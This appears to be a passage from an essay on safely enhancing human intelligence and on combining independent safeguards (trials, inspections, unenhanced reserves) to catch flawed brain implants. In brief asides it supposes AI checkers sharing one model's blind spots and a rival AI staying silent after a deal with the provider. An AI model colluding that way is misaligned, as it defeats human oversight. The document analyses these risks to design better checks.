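Larger changes raise a harder problem because they can produce brains unlike any that people have experience with. A modest enhancement can stay within the range of existing human brains, so people have some idea of how someone with such a brain behaves. Brains cope well with ageing and many injuries, but they did not evolve to withstand designed changes to the systems that produce motives. Turning a person into a superintelligence without altering what they care about might require a theory of how values survive such changes, which might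 be as hard to find as a theory for making a superintelligent AI safe.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that people have an advantage over AI developers because they can observe their own minds from the inside. On this view, someone who becomes better at introspection as well as more intelligent can notice a change in their values and correct it. The post proposes an interface that repeatedly converts its signals back into ordinary brain activity, so that the user can follow what it is doing. It proposes choosing people with long records of helping others and enhancing them in groups, so that one person's oddities do not decide the outcome. A commenter would also look for people who had kept promises that required sacrifice when they expected no reward.

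This is a reasonable way to choose volunteers, but the claim about introspection is doubtful. Meier and D'Sa noted that patients with brain stimulators often can't tell the effects of the current from their own thinking, and a person whose implant had changed their standards might approve of the change on reflection. The post concedes that it has no good answer yet on what kind of device would greatly raise ability while preserving introspection, and no tools for dealing with changes in motive that are hard to predict. A human-led first step is therefore most useful for producing better checkers, and doesn't show that a long series of further steps would be safe.

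### Combinations that add real independence

Officials can partly measure how often two checks miss the same flaws. They could ask engineers to plant 1,000 flaws in dummy designs and record which ones each check misses. If each check misses 100 flaws and the checks are independent, both should miss about ten of the same ones. If both miss the same 80, using both is little better than using one. The exercise will underestimate the overlap for flaws that no human engineer would think of, so it can show that a combination is bad but can't prove that one is good.

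Some combinations of safeguards look strong only because they produce several reports, which could all be wrong for the same reason. High satisfaction, frequent renewals and low exit rates all depend on what recipients want, so an implant that makes people loyal could produce all three whether or not it is good. Approval from five AI checkers has a similar weakness if they come from the same original model, as does approval from a series of panels whose members have all taken the provider's earlier enhancements.

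A long trial and an inspection for hidden receivers work much better together, provided that the people who run the trial don't use the inspectors' instruments. The trial can partly show what the implant does to people over many years, which inspectors can't tell. It can't test later updates to the implant, but the inspection can rule them out.

Rival AI systems can also help by raising objections, provided that a human laboratory tests each objection with equipment the rival didn't design. But a rival that has made a deal with the provider will stay silent, so people still need a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone finding a flaw.

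A reserve of unenhanced people with its own food, medicine and power adds the most protection to a trial when the two share no suppliers, since a mistake in the trial would then not harm the reserve. A way to leave adds protection for recipients, but less if the clinics that remove implants also certify them. A single corrupted organisation could then approve a bad implant and stop people from getting rid of it.

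For stepwise enhancement, the most independent arrangement would start with a group that people had enhanced without the provider's help. Every later panel would include unenhanced people with the power to stop the next step. Both groups would need old instruments, and records from before the provider existed. They could still all overlook the same well-hidden flaw, but the provider couldn't cause that by corrupting one laboratory or one early enhancement.
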